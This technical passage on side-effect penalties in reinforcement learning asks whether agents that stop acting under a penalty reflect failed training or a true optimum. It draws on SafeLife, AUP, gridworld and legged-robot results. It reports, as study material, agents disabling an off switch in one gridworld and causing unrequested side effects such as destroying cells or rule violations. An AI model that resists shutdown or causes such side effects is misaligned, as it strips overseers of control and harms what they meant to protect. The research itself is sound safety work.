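Any verdict applies only to the objective the learner received, the starting states used, and the policies counted as available. The examples in the table assume that the designer of the four-plan task knows only the ordinary plan and the crude bound.

| Verdict | Evidence required | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization failure | A policy that acts reliably scores higher than doing nothing | λ below 1.67 | Change the training |
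| True optimum | An upper bound on every policy's score equals the do-nothing score | λ of 5 or more | Change the penalty or its weight if the task should be done |
| Undecided | Neither of these, however many searches have failed | λ from 1.67 up to 5 | Report both limits, then look for a policy with a higher ratio or a tighter upper bound |

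## What the published side-effect experiments show

Few published cases of inaction have been shown to be either failed optimization or a true optimum. Most papers report the task reward and a separate side-effect score, but not the penalty the agent received in training, so a reader can't compute J. Calculations prove that inaction is optimal in one group of gridworlds. In SafeLife, several results suggest that optimization failed but don't prove it.

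### How SafeLife scores side effects

SafeLife takes place on a grid of cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three living neighbors. The agent walks among the cells and can add or remove one beside it. It earns 3 points for each living cell it adds to a blue goal square, 1 point for each red cell it removes, and 1 point for reaching the exit. Green patterns don't affect the task reward, so an agent without a penalty gains nothing by sparing them. Some levels also contain spawners, which produce yellow cells at random.

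The side-effect score compares the board the agent leaves behind with one on which it never acted. Wainwright and Eckersley run both boards for another 1,000 steps, record how often each cell is green, and measure how much they would have to move or add to turn one record into the other. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh give an example in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* where an agent scores 4/7 if it destroys four of seven green cells and 0 if it leaves them all alone.

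Wainwright and Eckersley use this score only for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn only to pass the test. Their training penalty counts cells of every color that differ from the starting state, so an agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### SafeLife 1.0: levels that stay still

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with PPO and raised the penalty slowly to its final weight during training. They tested each agent ten times on each of 100 levels. The exit opened once the agent had done half the task, and an episode ended after 1,000 steps if the agent had not left. On levels where nothing changes by itself, the results were:

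| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation: share of task done | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Creation: side-effect score | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Removal: share of task done | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Removal: side-effect score | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The researchers preferred λ = 1 as a compromise, although safety was still poor at that setting. They wrote that agents with larger penalties tend toward inaction and never complete their goals, but the table shows that agents at λ = 2 still did about a quarter of the creation task and half of the removal task.

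Complete inaction would have been an optimization failure on many of these levels. The penalty does not apply to goal squares, so an agent that builds a stable pattern inside them and changes nothing else earns a reward without a penalty, and scores higher than an inactive agent at every λ. Such policies probably exist, because Wainwright and Eckersley show one creation level that many agents complete safely even without a penalty in training.

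It is harder to tell whether the partial work at λ = 1.5 and 2 was optimal. At λ = 2, a creation agent gains 1 point if it changes one other cell while filling a goal square, but loses 1 point if it changes two, so an optimal agent would leave the second kind of square empty. The removal agent trained at λ = 2 did more of the task than the one trained at 1.5 and had a lower side-effect score, which suggests that training fell short. If its training penalty was also lower, it would score higher than the other agent at both weights. But the difference is small, and each figure comes from a single trained agent.

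Counting the changed cells once for each agent would settle such comparisons by giving its score at every λ. Undoing a goal loses its reward and restoring a cell cancels its penalty, so without discounting, J is the points gained on the final board, plus any point for the exit, minus λ times the number of changed cells. The agents used a discount factor of 0.97, so an exact comparison also needs the timing of each change. For example, an agent that restores a cell after 20 steps still incurs about 46 percent of the penalty.

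### SafeLife 1.0: levels with spawners

Spawners change the diagnosis because yellow cells appear whether or not the agent acts, and the starting-state penalty applies to them. These are the results for removal:

| λ | Share of task done | Average steps | Green side-effect score | Yellow side-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
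| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Yellow patterns vary so much by themselves that their score is about 0.1 even if the agent never touches them. The agent at λ = 1.5 therefore did almost nothing. The agents at λ = 0.5 and 1 destroyed yellow cells to keep the board close to its starting state.

Inaction at λ = 1.5 appears to have been an optimization failure. An inactive agent is penalized for every yellow cell that appears, while an agent that clears them avoids much of that penalty. If the agent trained at λ = 0.5 had a lower total penalty than a motionless one, it would score higher at every penalty weight, since it also earned more reward. Running the no-op policy on the same levels would show whether its penalty is higher. The argument would fail if most of the yellow cells were there from the start, because clearing those adds to the penalty.

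Agents may also have reached the time limit for reasons other than the excessive caution or ineptitude that Wainwright and Eckersley infer. The agent at λ = 0.5 did 70 percent of the task, yet it almost always stayed until the limit. In training, a new level followed each exit, and they explain that spawners produced large penalties soon after each new level began. Staying on a finished level may therefore have been the best choice under the training objective.

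### Navigation

In the navigation task, the agent only has to reach the exit, past fragile green patterns and yellow ones that regrow. Wainwright and Eckersley found that even small penalties nearly eliminated success and did not make the agents safer:

| λ | Levels completed | Average steps | Green side-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 473 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 968 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 3.4% | 980 | 0.75 |

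These agents were taking actions, since a motionless agent would have left the green patterns almost untouched. SafeLife prevents the cells around the agent from changing, so an agent that wanders or gets stuck among moving patterns disrupts those patterns just by being there.

Wainwright and Eckersley point out that their agent has no memory and can easily get caught in loops in front of obstacles. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent trained without a penalty had no memory either and still completed 64 percent of the levels. The penalty may have made the loops more common by discouraging detours. Training an agent with memory at the same penalty weights would test this.

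The penalties were also heavier than they look. The only task reward on a level is 1 point for reaching the exit, so at λ = 0.1 an agent that changes ten more cells than a motionless one loses the whole reward to the penalty. Discounting reduces the exit reward further. If every failed episode ran to the time limit, the successful ones took about 176 steps on average, and with a discount factor of 0.97 the exit reward would be worth about 0.005 at the start. The penalty for a single early change at λ = 0.1 would be twenty times as large, so standing still could be optimal from the start of many levels.

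The data are not enough to decide this case. The obvious policy to test is that of the agent trained without a penalty. Comparing its discounted reward and penalty with those of the no-op policy would show whether training missed a policy better than doing nothing.

### A later sweep and the opposite failure

*Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an article on the site of the experiment-tracking company Weights & Biases, reports later SafeLife experiments that cover many more penalty weights. In pattern removal with spawners, changing the weight made little difference while it was small. Above about 0.35, performance fell quickly and side effects soon dropped almost to zero. Side effects decreased only after performance had collapsed, so there was no useful middle range.

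An abrupt stop can be optimal only if acting and doing nothing have the same J at the penalty weight λ where the agent stops. The collapse can therefore be tested by computing J at λ = 0.35 for an agent trained just below that weight. If its score is well above the no-op policy's, it will still be higher at 0.36, because a small increase in λ changes J only slightly. The agents that stopped at 0.36 would then be optimization failures. If the two scores are almost equal, the collapse is consistent with a true optimum, although a more careful policy might still score higher than doing nothing.

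The agents in the transition look poorly trained. Weights & Biases reports that both safety and performance suffer there. If the training penalty and the side-effect score rank two agents in the same order, an agent that earns less reward and causes no fewer side effects than one trained at a lower penalty weight can't be optimal.

Pattern creation with spawners went wrong in the opposite way. The article rates each agent by

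score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1,000) − 200 × side effects

An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores 0, but every trained agent in the creation sweep kept acting and scored lower.

The same pattern appears if this formula is applied to the averages in SafeLife 1.0, taking the share of the task done as the reward and the green score as the side effects:

| Task | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
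|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation, still levels | −21 | −19 | −5 | −6 | −5 |
| Creation, with spawners | −15 | −15 | −24 | −12 | – |
| Removal, still levels | 26 | 33 | 36 | 24 | 31 |
| Removal, with spawners | 23 | 7 | 2 | −1 | – |

All nine creation agents rate below doing nothing, including those trained without a penalty, while eight of the nine removal agents rate above it.

The formula for these ratings gives side effects a fixed weight of 200 and measures them against a world without the agent, whereas λ changed from one training run to the next. The ratings are therefore not values of J, and a negative rating doesn't show that training failed on its own objective. An agent trained at λ = 0, for example, had no reason to avoid side effects. Showing such a failure would require the training penalty of each creation agent and of the no-op policy. The ratings also don't show that doing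 nothing is the best policy under the formula, because an agent that completed a little of the task without touching the green patterns would score above 0.

In the later navigation experiments, no agent reliably learned to walk through the yellow patterns and avoid the green ones. These experiments also varied the discount factor, which had only a weak effect on the overall score, much smaller than that of the penalty weight. This is evidence against discounting as the main reason for the failures.

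### Low side effects without a penalty

An incompetent agent can earn low reward and cause few side effects even without a side-effect penalty. Burden and colleagues trained SafeLife agents on the creation task without one and found that the episodes with the lowest rewards tended to have few side effects. They suggest that some of these agents were stuck in loops. Their safest agent on average, a DQN agent trained for only 5 million steps, passed just 4 percent of its levels. A penalty sweep therefore needs unpenalized agents for comparison, because low reward with few side effects does not reliably show that a penalty has stopped an agent.

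Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, describe a similar combination in agents that do have a safety term. Their method trains a second agent only to avoid side effects, and penalizes the main agent when its action probabilities differ from the second agent's. On still levels, doing nothing is optimal for the second agent because it receives no task reward, though policies that move without causing side effects may be equally good. Pulling the main agent too strongly toward the second agent can therefore make it inactive by design.

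Miret and colleagues report that changing the strength of this pull, or of an ordinary penalty, often traded high performance for low side effects. When performance and side effects were both low, the agent took no significant actions. They present the settings they judged best and call for future work to map the full trade-off. They also tested agents every 100,000 steps and kept the best ones, which are good candidates to compare with an inactive agent.

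### The attainable-utility sweep

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on an easier version of pattern creation without spawners. For each final value of the penalty weight λ, they trained with five random seeds on each of three sets of eight levels and averaged results over the last 100 episodes. Each run lasted 5 million steps. The agent learned the penalty during the first 1.1 million, and λ rose linearly to its final value over the remaining 3.9 million. The paper gives the starting value of λ as .01 in one paragraph and .001 elsewhere, including in the appendix.

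| Final λ | Task reward | Side-effect score | Reward per unit of side-effect score | λ after 1.4 million steps of the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 | 14.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 | 12.2 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 | 9.4 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 | – | 1.80 |

Only the agents with a final weight of 5 match the do-nothing policy exactly. The side-effect scores here use a different scale from those in SafeLife 1.0, and disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to the score.

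The last column, calculated from a start of .001, supports the explanation that Turner and colleagues favor, in which the penalty grows faster than the agent can adapt. In their main experiment, agents with a final weight of 0.1 needed about 1.4 million steps of penalized training to match the reward of unpenalized agents. In the sweep, the weight for the inactive agents passed 0.1 after only about 77,000 steps and reached 1.8 by 1.4 million, so these agents had little time to learn the task under a light penalty. The disagreement over the starting value hardly matters, because a start of .01 only changes the 77,000 steps to about 70,000.

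The ratio of reward to side effects also suggests that training fell short. For optimal agents, the ratio of reward to penalty cannot fall as λ increases, because a heavier penalty rules out the least efficient side effects first. Here, the ratio of reward to side-effect score falls from 14.1 to 9.4. Running the agent with a final weight of 0.1 in 45 percent of episodes and doing nothing in the rest would produce the same side-effect score as the agents at 0.5, with an average reward of 14.0 instead of 12.1.

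This does not prove that the agents at 0.5 and 1 were suboptimal. It would if the AUP penalty were proportional to the side-effect score, but AUP also penalizes actions that leave the green patterns intact, so the two need not be proportional.

The total AUP penalty of the agents trained at λ = 0.1, before multiplication by λ, could show whether the inactive agents failed to optimize. Ignoring discounting, if that penalty is below 30.9/5, or about 6.2 per episode, the agents trained at 0.1 score higher than doing nothing at λ = 5, and the inaction is an optimization failure. If the penalty is higher, the question remains open, because a more careful policy might still have a better ratio of reward to penalty. Until someone measures the penalty, the evidence favors optimization failure but doesn't establish it.

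Results for individual seeds would also help. An average reward of 12.1 at a final weight of 0.5 could mean that every agent did part of the task, or that about six of the 15 did nearly all of it while the others stood still. In the second case, the working agents might well show that the inactive ones had missed a better policy.

A second sweep shows that adding auxiliary reward functions can lower reward even when the weight stays the same. Turner and colleagues kept the final weight at 0.1 and increased the number of functions from one to eight. The reward fell from 30.9 to 0.2, but the side-effect score was still 1.27, so the agents were disturbing patterns without completing the task. This surprised Turner and colleagues, because extra auxiliary functions had reduced side effects in their gridworlds without harming performance.

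### A trade-off for optimal policies

Turner and colleagues attribute to Wainwright and Eckersley the suggestion that avoiding side effects must reduce performance on the task. They reply that this may be true for optimal policies but not necessarily for learned ones. Compared with agents trained without a penalty, their AUP agents earned 111 percent of the reward and caused 39 percent of the side effects in pattern creation with spawners.

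The reply is sound, because an agent that is optimal for the task reward alone already earns as much of it as any agent can, and a penalty cannot raise that amount. If a penalized agent earns more task reward, the unpenalized agent must not have learned its best policy. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn by giving it more informative feedback.

This matters for diagnosing inaction because it shows that PPO can fall short of the optimum in SafeLife even without a side-effect penalty. The reward earned by an agent trained without a penalty may therefore be lower than the reward available.

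### Gridworlds small enough to settle

In most of the gridworlds in *Conservative Agency*, doing nothing is a true optimum when λ is above 1. The final step to the goal is worth 1 − λ, which is then negative. No earlier step earns a reward and every penalty is at least zero, so every route to the goal has a negative total, while doing nothing scores exactly 0. This argument does not cover the gridworld in which the agent earns its reward for rescuing a vase.

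In the off-switch gridworld, the designers want the agent to accept shutdown. Turner and colleagues found that the version of AUP without a model of its environment left the switch alone only when the penalty weight λ was above 1. At those weights, the agent would not reach the goal in the other gridworlds either, so it left the switch alone because the penalty outweighed the reward for all such tasks. A version that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model left the switch alone at λ = 0.67, because it could foresee the delayed effect of disabling the switch.

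Krakovna and colleagues tested each penalty at eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and reported the weight that performed best by the designer's preferences. This is a reasonable way to compare penalties, but it doesn't show whether the agents stopped acting at other weights.

For some of those weights, we can calculate whether doing nothing is optimal. In one gridworld, the agent has to push a box to reach a goal worth 50. Under the plain unreachability penalty, any push incurs the maximum penalty of 1, because the agent can't restore both the box and its own position. At weights of 100 and 300, the agent would lose at least 100 to gain 50, so standing still is better unless waiting incurs more than 50 in movement penalties.

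In the sushi gridworld, the same penalty with a starting-state baseline gives the opposite result. The conveyor belt makes the starting state unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty stays at its maximum until the episode ends. Reaching the goal ends the episode and earns a reward of 50. At every penalty weight, going straight to the goal therefore scores higher than waiting, and an agent that stood still would have failed to optimize its objective.

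### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise inaction baseline partly because it gives inaction a penalty of zero. An agent trained this way can still avoid the penalty by doing nothing, so the same tests apply.

Li and Shi's language-model agents provide a clearer comparison. Agents trained on the penalty alone fell into the inaction trap, but those that also received the task reward kept a high success rate on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks and broke almost no rules. They took about as many actions as agents trained without the penalty.

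Li and Shi penalize rule violations that do not determine whether the task succeeds, such as repeating a request that someone has just refused. If the task can be finished without breaking any rule, doing so earns the full reward with no penalty and scores higher than doing nothing at every penalty weight. Inaction in such a task would always be an optimization failure, as long as the learner receives the task reward. Li and Shi caution that results varied widely at larger scales in the sweep that isolated the penalty's effect, so they report which agents kept working rather than precise magnitudes.

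*RLNVR* (2025) reports a looser parallel in text generation. Penalties for repetition, copying and similar faults together exceeded the typical reward of 0.1 to 0.8, and the model began to echo simple text. The paper describes this as giving up reward to avoid penalties. But echoing itself carried a penalty of 0.2 to 0.3, unlike a no-op under AUP, which carries none. The paper also gives 0.85 both as the combined penalty that caused the problem and as the reduced maximum after the fix, so readers cannot identify a critical weight. Scoring the echoes and a set of ordinary replies under the original penalties would show whether echoing was the best available policy or just the one that training found.

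## Repairing the training method

If some policy scores higher than doing nothing, the written objective already favors acting, so the designer should repair the training. Remedies include changing the penalty weight, the starting states or the data while the agent learns. By the end of training, the agent should be maximizing R − λP at the original λ.

### Penalty ramps

A penalty ramp starts with a small penalty weight and raises it to its final value as the agent learns. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* used one to keep ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 32 kg, from settling on standing still. The robot's network chose target positions for the joints, so it already behaved like a standing controller before any training. The researchers multiplied every cost that was not part of the task itself by a factor k, and updated k after each training iteration:

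k₀ = 0.3, kⱼ₊₁ = kⱼ^0.997

Since k is below 1, raising it to a power slightly below 1 moves it closer to 1. The formula gives these values:

| Training iteration | k |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.41 |
| 500 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 |
| 1,600 | 0.99 |

The penalty for missing the commanded velocity kept its full weight throughout, so the robot learned to walk first, and then to do so smoothly and efficiently. The researchers suspect that many other rising schedules would work about as well.

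The five-step task shows why a ramp helps. At λ = 1.5, an agent that starts at θ = 0.5 learns to do nothing, although always working would score 2.5. If the designer starts with 0.3 of the full weight (λ = 0.45), the agent learns to work. Once θ is above about 0.63, the designer can raise λ to 1.5 and the agent keeps working.

In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the reward was the velocity-tracking reward minus k times the sum of all the penalties, and k rose linearly from 0 to 1 during training. The researchers compared training with and without this ramp, using three random seeds for each. Without it, the agents learned more slowly, varied more between seeds and ended with a lower average reward. They kept their penalties low but followed the commanded velocity poorly. Since k was 1 for both groups by the end, the higher reward of the ramped agents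 shows that the others had missed a better policy.

The ramp alone was not enough. Another group of agents had the same ramp but faced rough terrain from the start instead of only near the end. Those agents also kept their penalties low and tracked velocity poorly.

In *GeCCo*, Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2025) tied the penalty to the agent's performance instead of to time. Their four-legged robot has to place its feet on a series of targets. The penalty for wrong or broken footholds starts at zero and grows with a difficulty level. The level rises when the robot completes at least 10 stages of footholds in an episode and falls when it completes fewer than 5, so the foothold penalty becomes lighter again if the robot stops stepping. Most of the penalties for rough or wasteful motion had fixed weights from the start. The paper's ablations test other parts of the method, so they don't show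 how much adjusting the foothold penalty contributed.

GeCCo also ends an episode if the robot makes no progress for 8 seconds. The robot earns a bonus for every step it stays alive, so a robot that stands still loses future reward. This discourages inaction, but unlike a ramp, it changes the objective permanently. A designer who adds such a rule has to include it when scoring the do-nothing policy.

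### Choosing the start, speed and end of a ramp

The starting penalty weight, k₀, has to be low enough for an untrained agent to learn to act. The ANYmal researchers advise choosing k₀ so that the robot doesn't tend to stand still early in training, and found that the first hundred iterations were enough to tune it. If the agent is already becoming less active by then, k₀ is too high.

Starting λ at zero avoids that problem but can teach the agent a careless way of doing the task. In the four-plan example, an agent trained at λ = 0 learns the ordinary plan. Once λ passes 1.67, that plan scores lower than doing nothing, and the agent may switch to doing nothing before it discovers the careful plan. The designer can reduce this risk by holding λ between 1 and 1.67 for a while. At λ = 1.3, for example, the careful plan scores 3.4, the ordinary plan 2.2 and doing nothing 0, so the agent can improve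 on the ordinary plan by becoming more careful but not by doing nothing.

The ramp has to be slow enough for the policy to adapt. If the five-step agent has not passed θ = 0.63 by the time λ reaches 1.5, further training leads it back to inaction. The SafeLife sweep by Turner and colleagues may have failed this way. To judge whether the ramp is slow enough, the designer should track R and P separately and compute J at the final weight. The reward the learner receives is a poor guide during a ramp, since the rising weight alone can lower it. If R starts to collapse, the designer can hold the weight steady or lower it until R recovers.

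A ramp leaves the final objective unchanged only if it reaches the full weight and the agent then trains there for some time. The ANYmal researchers chose the speed so that k would reach about 0.9 by the end of training, just short of the full value of 1. Stopping at 0.9 makes the penalty 10 percent lighter than the designer specified, which can matter near the critical weight. Suppose the intended weight in the four-plan example is 3.2. At 0.9 of that, λ is 2.88 and the careful plan scores 0.24, so the agent is right to act during training. At the full weight the same plan scores −0.4, and doing nothing is better. A ramp controlled by performance can also stop short of the full penalty, because the agent may never do well enough to reach it.

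After training with a gradually increasing penalty weight, the designer still has to compare the final policy's score with the score for doing nothing, both at the full weight. An agent that learned to work while the weight was low may keep working after the weight has risen far above the critical value, even though doing nothing would then score higher.

The do-nothing policy also earns part of Solo12's tracking reward, which is proportional to e^(−d²), where d is the difference between the commanded and actual velocities. Averaged over the full range of commands used in training, a motionless robot would earn about 32 percent of the maximum. The researchers began with slower commands and gradually widened the range. When the range is half as wide, standing still earns about 72 percent. A comparison made partway through training would therefore favor standing still more than one made with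 the final commands.

### Starting from a policy that already acts

The designer can start the agent with a working policy and train it at the full weight, instead of raising the weight gradually, so that the agent doesn't have to discover how to do the task while incurring the penalty. The policy can come from an agent trained without the penalty or at a lower weight, or from a network trained to imitate demonstrations.

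The best starting policy is the one that scores highest at the final penalty weight, which may not be the one that earns the most task reward. The Solo12 researchers also trained agents on velocity tracking alone. These agents tracked velocity very well, but their average reward was very low with the penalties included. For an agent that starts so far below the do-nothing score, doing nothing may be easier to learn than a better way of moving. Starting from an agent trained at a light penalty may avoid this problem.

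Demonstrations let the designer choose the behavior directly. For the parcel robot, a demonstrator can take the detour around the vase, so the agent never has to unlearn the shorter path. The quality of the demonstrations limits this method. Yoneda, Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026) note in *EFGCL* that the performance of imitated robot motions depends strongly on the reference motions. Collecting these by physically guiding a robot takes few resources, but the results depend on the operator's skill.

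Switching to the full penalty can also destroy the policy. Value estimates learned without the penalty are too high after the switch, so ordinary actions look worse than expected. The designer can freeze the policy while the value estimates adjust, then resume training it with small updates. The Solo12 researchers also used smaller updates when they introduced rough terrain, so that the robot would not forget how to walk on flat ground. They cut the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.001 and PPO's clip ratio, which limits how far each update can move the policy, from 0.2 to 0.05.

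This remedy doesn't change the final objective as long as the designer removes any reward for imitation before training ends. If the agent stops acting after that, this alone doesn't prove that the objective favors inaction.

### Starting episodes in varied states

The designer can also start some training episodes partway through the task, which lets the agent learn the last steps first, as in the five-step task. Half of ANYmal's training episodes began in a state from an earlier run and half in a randomly generated state. For a separate task, getting up after a fall, random joint positions often put parts of the robot inside one another, so the researchers dropped the simulated robot from 1 meter in a random pose, let the simulation run for 1.2 seconds, and started the episode from the resulting state. The same approach would suit other environments where a randomly chosen state may be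 impossible.

Starting episodes from varied states changes the average return that training maximizes, because the average now includes states where the agent would not normally begin. If the policy shares parameters across states, the agent can learn to start a task that is worth finishing only when it is already half done. The designer should therefore finish training from the real starting states, or at least evaluate the agent from them.

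If the penalty uses a starting-state baseline and an episode begins after the vase has broken, the baseline would include the broken vase, and the agent would not be penalized for it. The designer has to keep the original state as the baseline and count the penalty the agent would have incurred in reaching the episode's first state. The stepwise baseline avoids this problem.

Koren and colleagues tested policy gradient training on a ladder of five states, where the agent earns a reward only by moving right in the last one. Training that always began at the first state never found the reward. Training with starting states spread uniformly across the ladder led to the best policy, but progress was slow at first.

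### Exploring before optimizing

If the reward signal leads the agent toward inaction before it has ever succeeded, the designer can begin with a search that doesn't use the reward. GEP-PG, a method from Colas and colleagues, first builds up a varied set of behaviors, then trains DDPG on the recorded data.

For Continuous Mountain Car, three features described each run: the range of positions the car covered, its highest position and the energy it used. The search began with five random policies, then picked 45 random combinations of these features as goals. For each goal, it found the stored policy that had come closest, slightly changed that policy's parameters and recorded the result. A changed policy that missed its goal could still produce a new kind of run, which might help with a later goal.

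This search reached the goal in fewer than 4,000 steps on average, while DDPG often failed to reach it in 50,000. It did about as well with a simple linear policy as with DDPG's network. The search often succeeded during its five random trials, so the task was easy to explore once the penalty no longer discouraged the agent from using the engine.

However, GEP-PG did only slightly better than DDPG on this task, and worse than the search alone. It passed DDPG only the data from the search, so DDPG had to learn a new policy from scratch. A designer whose search finds a policy that scores higher than doing nothing should therefore save that policy and consider training from it directly.

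The combination was more useful on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for speed and loses some for effort. These are the average scores of the best policies from 20 seeds:

| Noise added to | DDPG | GEP-PG |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 3,943 | 5,033 |
| Network parameters | 5,445 | 6,118 |

The search alone scored 2,140, so DDPG was needed here to refine what the search found. Half-Cheetah gives the agent reward information at every step, so these results show the value of varied data but provide little evidence about whether it helps an agent escape inaction.

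The final objective stays the same if the stored rewards include the full penalty. If the penalty depends on estimates that change during training, as in AUP, the designer has to recompute it for the stored data. The method needs a learner that can use data from other policies. Colas and colleagues point out that PPO and TRPO cannot, because they learn only from their own recent behavior. Someone also has to choose the features, and a poor choice may direct the search toward differences unrelated to the task.

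### Potential-based shaping

Shaping adds extra rewards during training to guide the agent toward the task, but an arbitrary bonus can change which policy is best. In the five-step task, a bonus of 1 for each work step raises the critical weight from 2 to 3. At λ = 2.5, the agent would then learn to work, even though working scores −2.5 without the bonus.

Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

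F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Over a whole episode, the shaping adds the discounted potential of each intermediate state once and subtracts it once. If the potential is 0 when the episode ends, only −φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The shaping therefore changes every policy's score from s₀ by the same amount, including the score for doing nothing, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

For the five-step task at λ = 1.5, suppose the designer sets each potential to the score the agent can still earn by working to the end. There is no discounting. The reward for each action, including the shaping, is then:

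| Step | Potential | Work | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 0 | −5.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | −7 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 0 | −8.5 |

It now looks better to work than to wait at every step, even to an agent that has never finished the task. Always working still scores 2.5 more than doing nothing over the episode.

Shaping is safe because it changes every policy's score by the same amount. For the same reason, it leaves the slope of the expected score unchanged, so exact gradient training from θ = 0.5 would still end at inaction. Shaping can help when the problem comes from noisy samples or pessimistic value estimates, but it can't remove a true local optimum.

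In *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019) prove that, for one method that learns a table of values, adding a potential has the same effect as raising the initial estimates by that potential. They warn that this may not hold for neural networks. They also tested several kinds of shaping on Continuous Mountain Car, with ten trials each. When the car didn't reach the goal, it stayed at the bottom of the valley.

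| Shaping | Trials that learned to reach the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Potential based on position | 20% |
| Potential based on state and action, looking ahead | 40% |
| Potential based on state and action, looking back | 100% |

The position potential was higher when the car was closer to the goal. It helped little because the car must first back away from the goal to gain speed, which the shaping discouraged. The potentials that included actions favored pushing in the direction the car was already moving. In the looking-back version, the agent receives the potential of its current action minus γ⁻¹ times that of its previous one. These amounts also cancel over a long episode, but each one affects the learner immediately, before its value estimates have caught up.

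Xiao and colleagues prove that their method approaches a point where the original objective has almost no slope. Inaction can be such a point, so the proof doesn't guarantee escape. They also describe the penalty as a² per step, ten times the usual 0.1a², with a discount factor of 0.99. If that is accurate, a full-throttle run that succeeds after 100 steps scores about −27, which is worse than the zero for standing still. A gentler run might still score above zero, but until someone measures one that does, the motionless agents can't be called optimization failures.

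### Lookahead search

Ordinary policy gradient training evaluates each action as if the agent will follow its current policy afterward, so it undervalues the first step of a long task. Koren and colleagues instead evaluate each action as if the agent will follow the best plan for the next m steps and then return to its current policy.

In the five-step task, an inactive agent needs a search depth of 4 to reach the reward, because the search must cover the first action and four more. At λ = 1.5, a shallower search gives starting work a value of −1.5, since the best continuation is to stop at once. A depth of 4 gives it a value of 2.5, and the agent learns to work. At λ = 2.5, even the full search gives starting a value of −2.5, so the agent correctly does nothing. Search has an advantage here over a ramp, which can keep an agent working when it should stop.

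The experiments match this calculation. On the five-state ladder, training from the first state stayed stuck at depths up to 3 and found the best policy at depth 4. On the 10 × 10 grid with traps, a depth of 1 was enough to escape the starting corner. Koren and colleagues prove that increasing the depth never adds new points where training can get stuck, and that with unlimited depth only the best policies remain. They leave open whether some finite depth is always enough.

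Lookahead can temporarily lower the agent's score. In one example, a state leads either to a reward of 1 or to a loss of 10, depending on the agent's next action. The search immediately found the reward and moved the agent toward that state, but the agent had not yet learned to choose correctly there, so its score fell for a few iterations before rising to the best possible value. A designer who stopped training at the first drop would have missed the solution.

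The search maximizes the original objective, so the designer doesn't have to restore it afterwards. Its main limitation is that it is hard to scale. Koren and colleagues worked with small environments whose transitions they knew exactly, and left a version for neural networks to future work. In a large environment, the designer needs a model that predicts both rewards and side effects, and the number of possible action sequences can grow exponentially with search depth. Lookahead also helps little where rewards are easy to reach. In a randomly generated environment with frequent rewards, it did about as well as ordinary training.

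### Assistance that is later withdrawn

The designer can also make the task easier at first. Yoneda and colleagues trained an 18 kg four-legged robot to jump, backflip and flip sideways, helped by an upward force that acted for a tenth of a second in the simulator. The idea comes from gymnastics, where a coach supports the athlete during a difficult move. Each time the robot's success rate reached 60 percent, the researchers reduced the force by 1 percent of its original strength, until it was gone.

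In a comparison with ordinary PPO across ten random seeds, the robot with assistance learned to jump about twice as fast and learned both flips, which ordinary PPO failed to learn. For the backflip, forces between 140 and 210 newtons worked. A force of 100 newtons was too weak to help, and 250 was so strong that learning failed.

The method leaves the objective unchanged, because the reward stayed the same throughout and the final robot had no help. But if the success rate never reaches the threshold, the assistance never ends and the policy may depend on it. The evidence for penalized agents is indirect, because the flips were hard to discover by chance and the paper doesn't report that a penalty made the robot stand still.

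For a side-effect task, the designer could assist the agent by starting with a wider path around the vase and gradually narrowing it. The agent would learn the detour while it was easy. If the designer removed the vase at first, the agent might learn the straight path instead and have to unlearn it later.

### The cost of lowering the penalty weight

Permanently lowering λ instead of repairing the training can get an inactive agent to act, but it also changes which behavior is best.

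Suppose the designer of the four-plan task has chosen λ = 2, where the careful plan is optimal, but the untrained agent can carry out only the clumsy plan and so learns to do nothing. The designer lowers λ until the agent starts to act, which happens just below 1. At that weight the ordinary plan is optimal, and further training leads there:

| | Careful plan | Ordinary plan |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 6 | 10 |
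| Side effects | 2 | 6 |
| J at the lowered weight, λ = 0.9 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| J at the intended weight, λ = 2 | 2 | −2 |

The agent now causes three times the side effects of the careful plan and, by the designer's original standard, is worse than an agent that does nothing. Because the task reward is higher, the change looks like a success, and the designer may conclude that the task can't be done with fewer side effects, even though the careful plan was always available.

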